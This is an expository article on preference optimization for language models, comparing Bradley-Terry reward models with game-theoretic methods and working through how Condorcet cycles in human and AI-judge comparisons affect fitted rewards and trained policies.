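# Game-theoretic preference optimization and Bradley-Terry rewards: how each handles inconsistent human comparisons

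## Pairwise comparisons and how they form cycles

Preference optimization trains a language model using judgements that one response is better than another. The standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), condenses these judgements into one score per response and trains the model to produce responses with high scores. Scores always rank the responses, so they cannot represent a cycle, but a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newer methods based on game theory use the pairwise judgements directly instead of scores. They aim for a model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any rival, which is called the von Neumann winner.

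### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. This number is easy to write down for a board game but not for "a helpful answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring the objective from comparisons instead. The approach works because people can recognise a good answer much more easily than they can define one (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

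The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert also lists instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparisons mostly shape style, tone and other qualities that no program can check, and people are likely to disagree about these qualities.

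A rater, either a person or an AI judge, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw the responses side by side and answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Standard pipelines typically keep only the prompt, the winner and the loser. Large developers employ full-time annotators for this work, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes asking ordinary users instead. Human comparisons are expensive, and Lambert gives an example of a small data contract that costs about $500,000. AI judges are far cheaper, and academic studies find their comparisons about as useful for training, though Lambert reports that the leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive asset.

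To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response y to response y' depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, and training adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty small.

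The last step changes the policy, meaning the probability distribution over responses from which the language model draws its answer. Write π for the policy under training and π_ref for the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Developers maximise

(average of r(y) when π generates y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and a policy optimized too hard for its reward drifts away from what people wanted.

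If the policy could take any shape, the best one would have π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/τ). A score gap of 1.1 between two responses means that three raters in four prefer the higher-scoring one. Training with τ = 1 multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 3, while training with τ = 0.1 multiplies them by about 60,000. At the smaller τ, a fairly ordinary majority becomes near-certainty, so a seemingly minor error in the scores can greatly affect the model's answers.

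All of this assumes that one score per response can represent everyone's opinion. As Halpern and colleagues spell out, this means treating raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared view.

### Twenty raters and a cycle

To see how the assumption fails, suppose every rater has compared every pair of responses to one prompt. The results form a preference matrix, whose entry P(y ≻ y') is the share of judgements that prefer y to y'. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the game-theoretic methods, defines the same entry as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. The two entries for a pair add up to 1, and the entry for a response against itself is one half. The margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') minus one half, so it is positive when y beats y'.

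Two more terms come from voting theory and are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about the problem in 1785. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. A Condorcet cycle is a loop of responses in which each beats the next by a majority and the last beats the first.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that if no pair is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Under these conditions, each response loses to at least one other, so a path that moves from each response to one that beats it can always continue. With finitely many responses, the path must eventually return to one it has already visited. A cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner. If A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response beats all three, the fourth is a Condorcet winner.

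Now for a concrete case. A user writes that they have just lost their job. Response A is mostly consolation, B mixes consolation with advice, and C is a dense list of practical steps. Twenty raters rank the three:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 7 | C | A | B |

The first and third groups put A above B, which makes 15 of 20, so P(A ≻ B) = 0.75. The first and second groups put B above C: 13 of 20, or 0.65. The second and third groups put C above A: 12 of 20, or 0.60. The full preference matrix, with each entry giving the share that prefers the row to the column, is:

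| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and there is no Condorcet winner. The margins around the loop are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. This cycle occurs even though every rater has a consistent ranking and nobody made a mistake or changed their mind.

The three rankings produce a cycle whenever each group is smaller than half the population, because each majority in the cycle consists of everyone outside one group. If one group had held 11 of the 20 raters, its ranking would have been the majority's ranking on every pair. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) works through the same three rankings with arbitrary group shares. Munos and colleagues show that three raters are enough to produce a cycle, with a two-thirds majority on each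 comparison.

This loop would probably go unnoticed in a real dataset, because collected comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. If each prompt comes with only one pair of responses, the records for that prompt cannot contain a loop.

### Three sources of a cycle

Disagreement among consistent raters can produce a cycle, even when the raters don't disagree about values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The three would rank the replies to the jobless user differently because they are judging different qualities. Clearer instructions would fix this, but the preference matrix looks the same whether raters disagree about values or about what "helpful" means.

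A cycle can also come from a single rater who gives contradictory answers. Ghafouri and colleagues review sixty years of behavioural research on how people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is salient. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one response slightly better.

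A rough calculation shows how often such inconsistency could produce cycles. Suppose a rater ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer with probability e on each pair, independently. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 68% agreement corresponds to e = 0.2. The rater's answers to the three pairs form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16%. A rater answering by coin flip would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three pairs are cyclic, a count given in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010). The 16% is only an illustration, since the calculation treats a five-point scale as a two-way choice and assumes that all pairs are equally hard.

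The remaining source of cycles is a rater who weighs several criteria differently from pair to pair. Say that A contains two useful steps, B four and C six, and that A is the warmest reply and C the coldest. The rater picks the more useful reply if the two differ by more than two steps, and otherwise picks the warmer one. He picks A over B and B over C on warmth, but C over A on usefulness. Because his rule involves no randomness, he would give the same three answers if asked again next week. Psychologists call this pattern a lexicographic semiorder, in which the chooser goes through the criteria one at a time until the options differ enough on one of them.

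Separating these explanations takes a lot of data. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on an earlier experiment of the same name, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed the choices of 30 people who had each compared pairs of gambles 200 times. They fitted models in which people had shifting but consistent rankings, had one ranking but made errors, or applied criteria in turn. For nine of the 30 people, the evidence was too weak to choose between the models.

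### The sum test

There is a cheaper check that settles some cases. Take the three statements around the loop: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A. A rater with a ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two. Someone who ranks A over B over C agrees with the first two, for instance, and someone who ranks C over B over A agrees only with the last. Agreeing with all three or with none is itself a cycle. So if every rater has a ranking, the average number of agreements lies between 1 and 2, and that average is exactly

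P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A)

If the sum is above 2, some individual raters must therefore have given cyclic answers, and their share is at least the sum minus 2. If the sum is below 1, some raters must have given answers that cycle in the opposite direction, and their share is at least 1 minus the sum.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the test with two academic advisers who repeatedly choose where to meet a student. The first picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. She follows a consistent rule, choosing the place nearest to that day's classroom, but her three classrooms give three different rankings. Her three probabilities sum to exactly 2. The second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time. His majority choices form a ranking, A then B then C, but his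 probabilities sum to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

So a majority cycle and a failed sum test can each occur without the other. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) makes the same point about choices made by language models. With up to five responses, if every triple passes the test, some mixture of rankings reproduces the whole matrix. Larger sets need further conditions.

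For the twenty raters, the sum is 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 2.00, the highest value consistent raters can reach. Each of the twenty agrees with exactly two of the three statements.

Passing the test does not show that every rater is consistent. The same preference matrix would result from ten people who all prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, plus five who rank A over C over B, three who rank B over A over C, and two who rank C over B over A. Half of these raters are cyclic. Random slips are also hard to detect. A rater who ranks A over B over C but slips with probability e on every pair has a sum of 2 − e, so the slips move the total down, away from the threshold. The test responds to cycles that lean consistently in one direction.

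Sampling error blurs it further. If a different random group of 20 people judged each pair, the sum would have a standard error of about 0.18, and a population whose true sum is exactly 2 would measure above 2 roughly half the time. An AI judge largely avoids this problem when its output probabilities are available, because each choice probability can be read directly from them, as Song and colleagues did.

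The training procedure receives only the comparisons and has to produce a policy from them, whatever their origin. If the model always gives the same response, most of the 20 raters would prefer another: 12 prefer C to A, 15 prefer A to B, and 13 prefer B to C. A Bradley-Terry reward ranks the three by average win rate, known as the Borda score. But a policy is a probability distribution, so the model could also vary its responses. Which response, or mixture of responses, should it give?

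## What a Bradley-Terry reward does with a cycle

A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the twenty raters' comparisons ranks A first, C second and B third. Without a KL penalty, the trained model gives A every time, although 12 of the 20 raters preferred C to A. This happens because the fit must match each response's total number of wins, but not the result of any particular pair.

### Matching total wins

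Write n(y, y') for the number of times raters compared y with y'. The likelihood is the probability of all the recorded judgements under a given set of scores. Its logarithm is

ℓ(r) = Σ n(y, y') · [P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + P(y' ≻ y) log σ(r(y') − r(y))]

where the sum runs over the pairs of responses. This is the total training penalty with its sign reversed, so training makes ℓ as large as possible.

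Now raise a single score, r(y), by a tiny amount. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and after some cancelling ℓ changes at the rate

Σ n(y, y') · [P(y ≻ y') − σ(r(y) − r(y'))]

where the sum runs over the responses y' that raters compared with y. At the best fit no small change helps, so this rate is zero for every response:

Σ n(y, y') · P(y ≻ y') = Σ n(y, y') · σ(r(y) − r(y'))

The left side is the number of comparisons that y won, and the right side is the number of wins the scores predict for it. The two totals must be equal, but the individual terms can differ widely.

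If raters see every pair equally often, the counts n(y, y') are all equal and drop out of this condition. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(y')) over all responses y'. This function increases with t, and f(r(y)) equals the sum of y's win rates against the other responses plus one half, which comes from comparing y with itself. So a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate, which is its Borda score.

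The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives candidates points by rank. With three candidates, first place earns two points and second place one. The twenty raters give A 23 points, C 19 and B 18. Each response takes part in 40 comparisons, so the average win rates are 0.575 for A, 0.475 for C and 0.45 for B. The fitted rewards, shifted to sum to zero, are about 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B.

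| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 58% |
| B over C | 65% | 48% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

Every prediction is too low by the same 17 percentage points. The fitted ranking of A, C, B also contradicts two of the three majorities, since most raters prefer B to C and C to A. The ranking A, B, C would have contradicted only the weakest majority, which prefers C to A.

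The gaps between the scores are small, but training can magnify them. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often, a model trained with a KL penalty of τ = 1 gives A about 40% of the time. This rises to 91% at τ = 0.1 and 100% with no penalty. A small change in the raters can also change which response is favoured. If two of the eight raters who rank A over B over C switched to C over A over B, C would have the highest Borda score, and a model trained without the penalty would always give C instead of A. Munos and colleagues show the same effect in a population of three nearly equal groups, where an arbitrarily small shift in the group sizes changes which response the model gives exclusively.

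### Hidden context and the Borda rule

The derivation does not depend on why raters disagreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) turned this into a general theorem about hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and any passing mood or error. Whatever the hidden context, the learned scores rank responses by Borda score.

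The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, a response that won every comparison would have no best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked at what pooling does to a real dataset. In HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot comparisons, some raters picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, and the model trained on helpfulness did so for 52.4%. Trained on both, the model did so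 for 25.1%. Nobody had chosen that compromise between the two instructions. It came out of adding up wins from raters who were answering different questions. (The same work proposes learning a range of scores for each response, so that such conflicts remain visible.)

An and Du (2026) argue more generally in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective can act as a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral about how to combine opinions. There are respectable arguments for Borda's rule, but most developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model have probably not considered them.

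### What the scores leave out

Any table of margins splits into a part made of score differences and a cyclic part, and a single score per response can represent only the first. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) bases a ranking method, now known as HodgeRank, on this split. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit the observed margins by least squares. In the errors that remain, each response's surpluses and deficits cancel, which is why the errors here are all 17 points.

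When raters have compared all pairs equally often, the best scores are simple to compute. Add up a response's margins over the others and divide by the number of responses. For A this is (0.25 − 0.10)/3 = 0.05, and B and C get −0.033 and −0.017. The split is then:

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| B over C | 0.150 | −0.017 | 0.167 |
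| C over A | 0.100 | −0.067 | 0.167 |

The circulating part is the average margin around the loop. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total. The circulating part accounts for 88% of that total, and the scores that determine the model's behaviour come from the other 12%.

Multiplying the HodgeRank scores by four gives almost exactly the Bradley-Terry rewards, because the logistic function has a slope of one quarter at zero and all the fitted probabilities here are near one half. The match is worse when majorities are lopsided. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) apply the split to log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as differences between scores. They note that with win-loss data the usual fit does not recover the score part exactly, even if every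 pair has equal weight. For the twenty raters, the log-odds split gives scores of 0.23, −0.07 and −0.16, the same ranking with slightly wider gaps.

A developer who looks only at fitted Bradley-Terry scores cannot distinguish unanimous, strongly held cyclic preferences from complete indifference. Suppose raters compare each pair ten times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score, just as they would if everyone had tossed a coin. No Bradley-Terry model could plausibly have produced these data, since a bound in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) puts their probability below one in a billion, whatever the scores.

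This is why Jiang and colleagues want every ranking to come with the size of the leftover part, which they call a "certificate of reliability". When the leftover part is small, the scores describe the comparisons well, but when it is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to treat the ranking as more informative than the cycles.

The leftover can also show where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose combined preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. A ranking of the six foods is reliable between the groups but meaningless within them. Similarly, a reward model could be good at separating careful answers from careless ones while its ordering of several careful answers means little.

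### The ranking depends on which pairs raters see

So far every pair has had equal weight. If raters with the same opinions compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other two pairs, the fitted rewards become about 0.22 for C, −0.09 for A and −0.13 for B, so unpenalised training now always gives C. C's reward overtakes A's once raters compare A with C more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. At exactly twice as often, the two rewards are equal because A and C have the same number of wins from the same number of comparisons.

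B can also come first. If raters compare A with B only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fitted order is B, C, A. Any ranking must contradict at least one majority in the cycle, and errors on a rarely compared pair add the least to the training loss. Here the ranking contradicts the largest majority in the population, the 75% who prefer A to B.

In language model training, the pairs depend on what the model writes. If both responses come from the same policy, a pair's frequency is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities. A policy that gives B a tenth as often as A or C produces exactly the data that put C first. Munos and colleagues prove that, unless the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences perfectly, the best-fitting reward changes with the policy that generates the data. They start from the condition on total wins, which in their setting means that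 the best-fitting scores correctly predict each response's win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons. Suppose these scores mispredict how often y beats y'. If the policy starts to produce y' more often, that pair gets more weight, and the old scores no longer predict y's win rate correctly, so they cannot be the best fit to the new comparisons.

This matters most when developers alternate between training and collecting new comparisons. Suppose the current policy gives A ten times as often as B or C. Raters then rarely compare B with C, and the new reward ranks C first. If training makes C ten times as common as the others, the next reward ranks B first, and once the policy mostly gives B, the reward after that ranks A first again. The developers would see the preferred answer change every round and might well conclude that their raters kept changing their minds.

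A preference model avoids this in principle, because it takes both responses as input and learns each entry of the preference matrix separately. How often a pair appears affects only how precisely the model learns that pair's entry. Munos and colleagues add that sampling still matters when data is limited or the network is imperfect, because the model will be less accurate on pairs it has seldom seen.

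Another remedy keeps the ranking but stops it from depending on how often each pair is compared. Public leaderboards such as LM Arena, where people compare answers from competing language models, use Bradley-Terry scores to rank whole models. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the win probabilities first and then computing whichever summary the leaderboard uses, such as the Borda score. For the twenty raters, the Borda score would put A first however often each pair came up, provided every pair came up sometimes, but the scores would still leave out the cycle.

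### Preferences that fail without a cycle

Bradley-Terry scores can also go wrong when the preferences contain no cycle, because the model constrains the sizes of the majorities as well as the ranking. If the preferences come from scores, the log-odds of each comparison, log(P/(1 − P)), is a difference between two scores, and these differences cancel to zero around any loop. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, when the comparisons connect all the responses, scores that reproduce every probability exist if and only if the sum around every loop is zero. For A over B, B over C and C over A, the log-odds are 1.10, 0.62 and 0.41, which add up to 2.12.

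Suppose that, among three other responses, D beats both E and F with 60% of the raters, and E beats F with 90%. The ranking D, E, F agrees with every majority, and D is a Condorcet winner. But a Bradley-Terry model that matched the win rates for D over E and E over F would predict that D beats F with about 93% of the raters, not 60%. With evenly sampled pairs, the average win rates are 0.60 for D, 0.65 for E and 0.25 for F, so E gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that D would lose to E, 46% to 54%.

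Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, introduced this family of examples for Elo, the chess rating system that uses the same formula. One player narrowly beats two others, and one of those two beats the other by a wide margin. Elo can rank the player with the wide margin first, above the player who beats both others. In the D, E and F example, E ranks first whenever D's win rate against each of the others is below (1 + δ)/3, where δ is E's win rate against F.

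Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would rank D, E and F correctly, so fitting the scores differently could fix that failure. No choice of scores can represent the cycle among A, B and C. Bertrand and colleagues describe games as sums of simpler games, in each of which every player has two numbers instead of a single score. This form can express cycles, and they report that it predicts real-world games clearly better than Elo does.

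*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens reward models to Copeland's rule, which picks the response that beats the most others. But the formula in the paper adds up margins, as Borda's rule does. The two rules give the same answer in the paper's own example because every preference there is unanimous or evenly split. In the D, E and F example, Copeland's rule would pick D, while the Bradley-Terry reward picks E. Among the twenty raters, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, since each response beats one other and loses to one.

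Even when Bradley-Terry scores fit the comparisons perfectly, average score and win rate can favour different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose exact scores are 0, log 2 and log 9, where the model can produce the best response only if it produces the worst one twice as often. That mixture has an average score of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the middle response, so maximising the reward selects the mixture. But the middle response beats the mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. The KL penalty can create a milder version of this conflict, because it keeps the model close to the proportions of its reference policy. The example is narrow, though, and without such a restriction, maximising reward and maximising win rate both select the best response.

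Scores that fit the comparisons exactly can still be poor measures of quality. If hurried raters consistently favour familiar formats or short answers, the scores can reproduce this habit perfectly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* notes that such a habit reverses the ranking of a pair whenever it outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed.

### Why developers use scores anyway

Scalar rewards are popular mainly because comparisons are scarce. A preference matrix for 100 responses has 4,950 separate entries, while Bradley-Terry scores have 99 free parameters, because only differences between scores matter. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this as trading expressive power for economy. A neural reward model doesn't store a separate number for every response, but it benefits from the same restriction.

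The restriction lets the model learn from indirect evidence. If raters have compared D with E and E with F, the scores also predict how D would do against F. Unlike a plain count of wins, a Bradley-Terry fit uses this evidence and accounts for the strength of each response's opponents. For example, when raters compare A mostly with C, the strongest response, A wins 43% of its comparisons and B wins 45%, but the fit still ranks A above B.

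Indirect comparisons predict a preference reliably only if the model's assumption holds. If the twenty raters had never compared A with C, the scores would predict an 85% chance that A beats C, when only 40% of the raters prefer A. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out that scores can also be unstable when few comparisons link one group of responses to another, though it calls the model simple, interpretable and computationally convenient.

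Pooling also helps with noise. Some loops in a small dataset exist only because a few raters made mistakes or the sample was unlucky, and discarding those loops improves the estimates. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of well-behaved random noise to every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The result doesn't cover groups of raters who want different things, since their disagreements vary from response to response.

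Large differences in quality are also easier to learn than small ones. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies the reward that a dataset yields when the Bradley-Terry model isn't assumed to be true. It finds that a target reward with a large margin is easier to learn. Scores should therefore work best early in training, when many responses are clearly bad and raters mostly agree about them.

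Ranking 100 responses takes 100 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 4,950 runs of a preference model. Developers can also sort responses by score and read the top ones for signs that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. A reward gives training a fixed target, whereas a win rate is defined only against a specified opponent.

These advantages are substantial if the cyclic part of the comparisons is small or mostly noise. It is neither in the twenty-rater example, but that example was invented to contain a cycle.

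## How often human and AI judgements are cyclic

Nobody seems to have counted majority cycles in human judgements of language model answers. Related evidence comes from psychology experiments on repeated choice, theorems about groups of voters, and tests of AI judges that compare every pair. When one person's choices are cyclic, the usual explanation is that their ranking changes from day to day. AI judges gave cyclic verdicts in roughly 4% to 23% of tested cases, depending on the judge. For groups of people, the predicted rate of cycles ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the assumed distribution of opinions.

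### Individual people

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Majorities chose X over Y (39 students), Y over Z (57) and Z over X (33).

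This cycle arose differently from the one among the twenty raters. Seventeen of May's students individually gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction, and each time chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities. Majorities of the other 45 preferred Y to X, by 23 to 22, and both to Z, so there would have been no cycle without the seventeen. The three shares add up to 2.08, so the sum test proves only that at least five students were cyclic.

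In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for cycles that the same person would repeat. He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Someone following a lexicographic semiorder would ignore small differences in odds, so they would choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the first and last. From 18 students, Tversky picked eight because they leaned this way in a trial session, then showed them each pair 20 times. Several made the predicted cyclic choices more often than not.

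But a person, like the adviser with three classrooms, can make cyclic choices because their ranking changes from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiments on this basis and found that many datasets designed to produce cyclic choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings. Tversky did not report the sum test, but his data pass it.

The dispute continues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of the lottery task and found many people whose majority choices broke transitivity in a predictable way. *Risky decision making*, however, describes recent failed attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Ranyard and Taylor looked at majority choices, so their result does not by itself contradict the reanalysis.

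Unstable choices are much easier to find than cyclic ones. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people chose repeatedly among five items, up to 15 times for each of the ten pairs. Those with ventromedial frontal damage often changed their minds, but a mixture of consistent rankings could still account for their choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and looked for raters who had scored similar prompts at least 15 points apart. They found that the typical rater did this routinely, rather than only a few careless ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response much better chose the same side again only 74% of the time. Both results show noise or shifting opinions, but they don't show cycles, because neither involves a rater comparing three responses in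 all three pairs.

### Groups of raters

The most general results about groups come from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Liu, Long and colleagues. They require only that the majority's choice in every pair get the higher score, whatever the size of the majority. This is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's. If no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

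If the preferences contain a cycle, no scores can match them all, because scores cannot decrease all the way around a loop. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the rest. We can give it the top score, set it aside and repeat with the remaining responses. For D, E and F, this produces the order D, E, F, which the Bradley-Terry fit missed.

Checking triples is also enough to detect any cycle, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. If 3 beats 1, then 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle. If 1 beats 3, then 1, 3 and 4 do.

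How likely is a cycle? With three responses there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among them are cyclic. The chance climbs quickly as responses are added. For n responses and at least three raters, they prove that it is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the simplest version of the theorem, each rater draws a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with a probability proportional to its weight among those left.

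A rough argument explains the exponential. Three raters who each rank three responses at random produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or one in 18. A set of 100 responses contains 33 separate triples. The raters' orders within different triples are independent, so the probability that no triple is cyclic is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. The chance of at least one cycle among the 100 responses is therefore at least about 85%, and the same argument gives at least 99.7% for 300 responses.

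This is weaker evidence about human opinion than it looks. Under the Luce model, a rater puts y above y' with probability w(y)/(w(y) + w(y')), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. The population these raters come from therefore has no cycles, and a reward model could represent it perfectly. The cycles appear only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of the population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, three raters produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, while a very large panel would almost never produce one.

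Liu and colleagues keep the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows, and they keep the weights between fixed bounds. A long list must therefore contain many responses with nearly equal weights, and a small panel's preferences are bound to form a cycle among some of them. The theorem describes a real problem for a developer who has three people rank hundreds of responses, but it gives no reason to think that a whole population's preferences are cyclic.

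A cycle in a long list could be harmless if it involved only poor responses. But Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, which matters for the game-theoretic methods.

Real opinions can also have a structure that the Luce model excludes. Suppose everyone agrees that the replies to the jobless user run from warm (A) through mixed (B) to practical (C). Each rater has a favourite point on this line and likes a reply less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and if there are no ties, majority votes between pairs of replies always form a ranking. No rater ranks B last, because B lies between the other two. The Luce model can't rule this out, because it gives every ranking some chance of appearing, including those with B last.

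Seven of the twenty raters put B last. If those seven had ranked C over B over A instead of C over A over B, B would have beaten A by 12 to 8 and C by 13 to 7, and there would have been no cycle. Reordering the replies on the line would not help with the original rankings, because some group ranks each reply last.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure with metrics in place of raters. They used results for 23 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Each metric, such as accuracy, speed or output length, ranks the models on each subject. Searching over sets of three metrics, they found a majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject.

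The two results are compatible because the first required only one cycle per subject among many possible combinations. Metrics differ from people, but the example shows that the measured frequency of cycles depends heavily on whether a researcher searches for a cycle or examines a typical case.

### AI judges

AI judges are easier to study because researchers can have them compare every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used the instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. For each instruction, they had a judge compare all three pairs of answers from three models. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, averaged the judge's probabilities, and calculated the share of instructions on which the three preferences were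 inconsistent.

| Models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly better, two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements were cyclic only slightly less often than the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, but it was least consistent when the three models being compared were about equally good. Late in training, a model's responses to a prompt are probably also close in quality, because they are all reasonable.

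Much of the inconsistency came from position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders gave 17% to 44% fewer inconsistent cases than assigning positions at random. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close, the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cycles more common.

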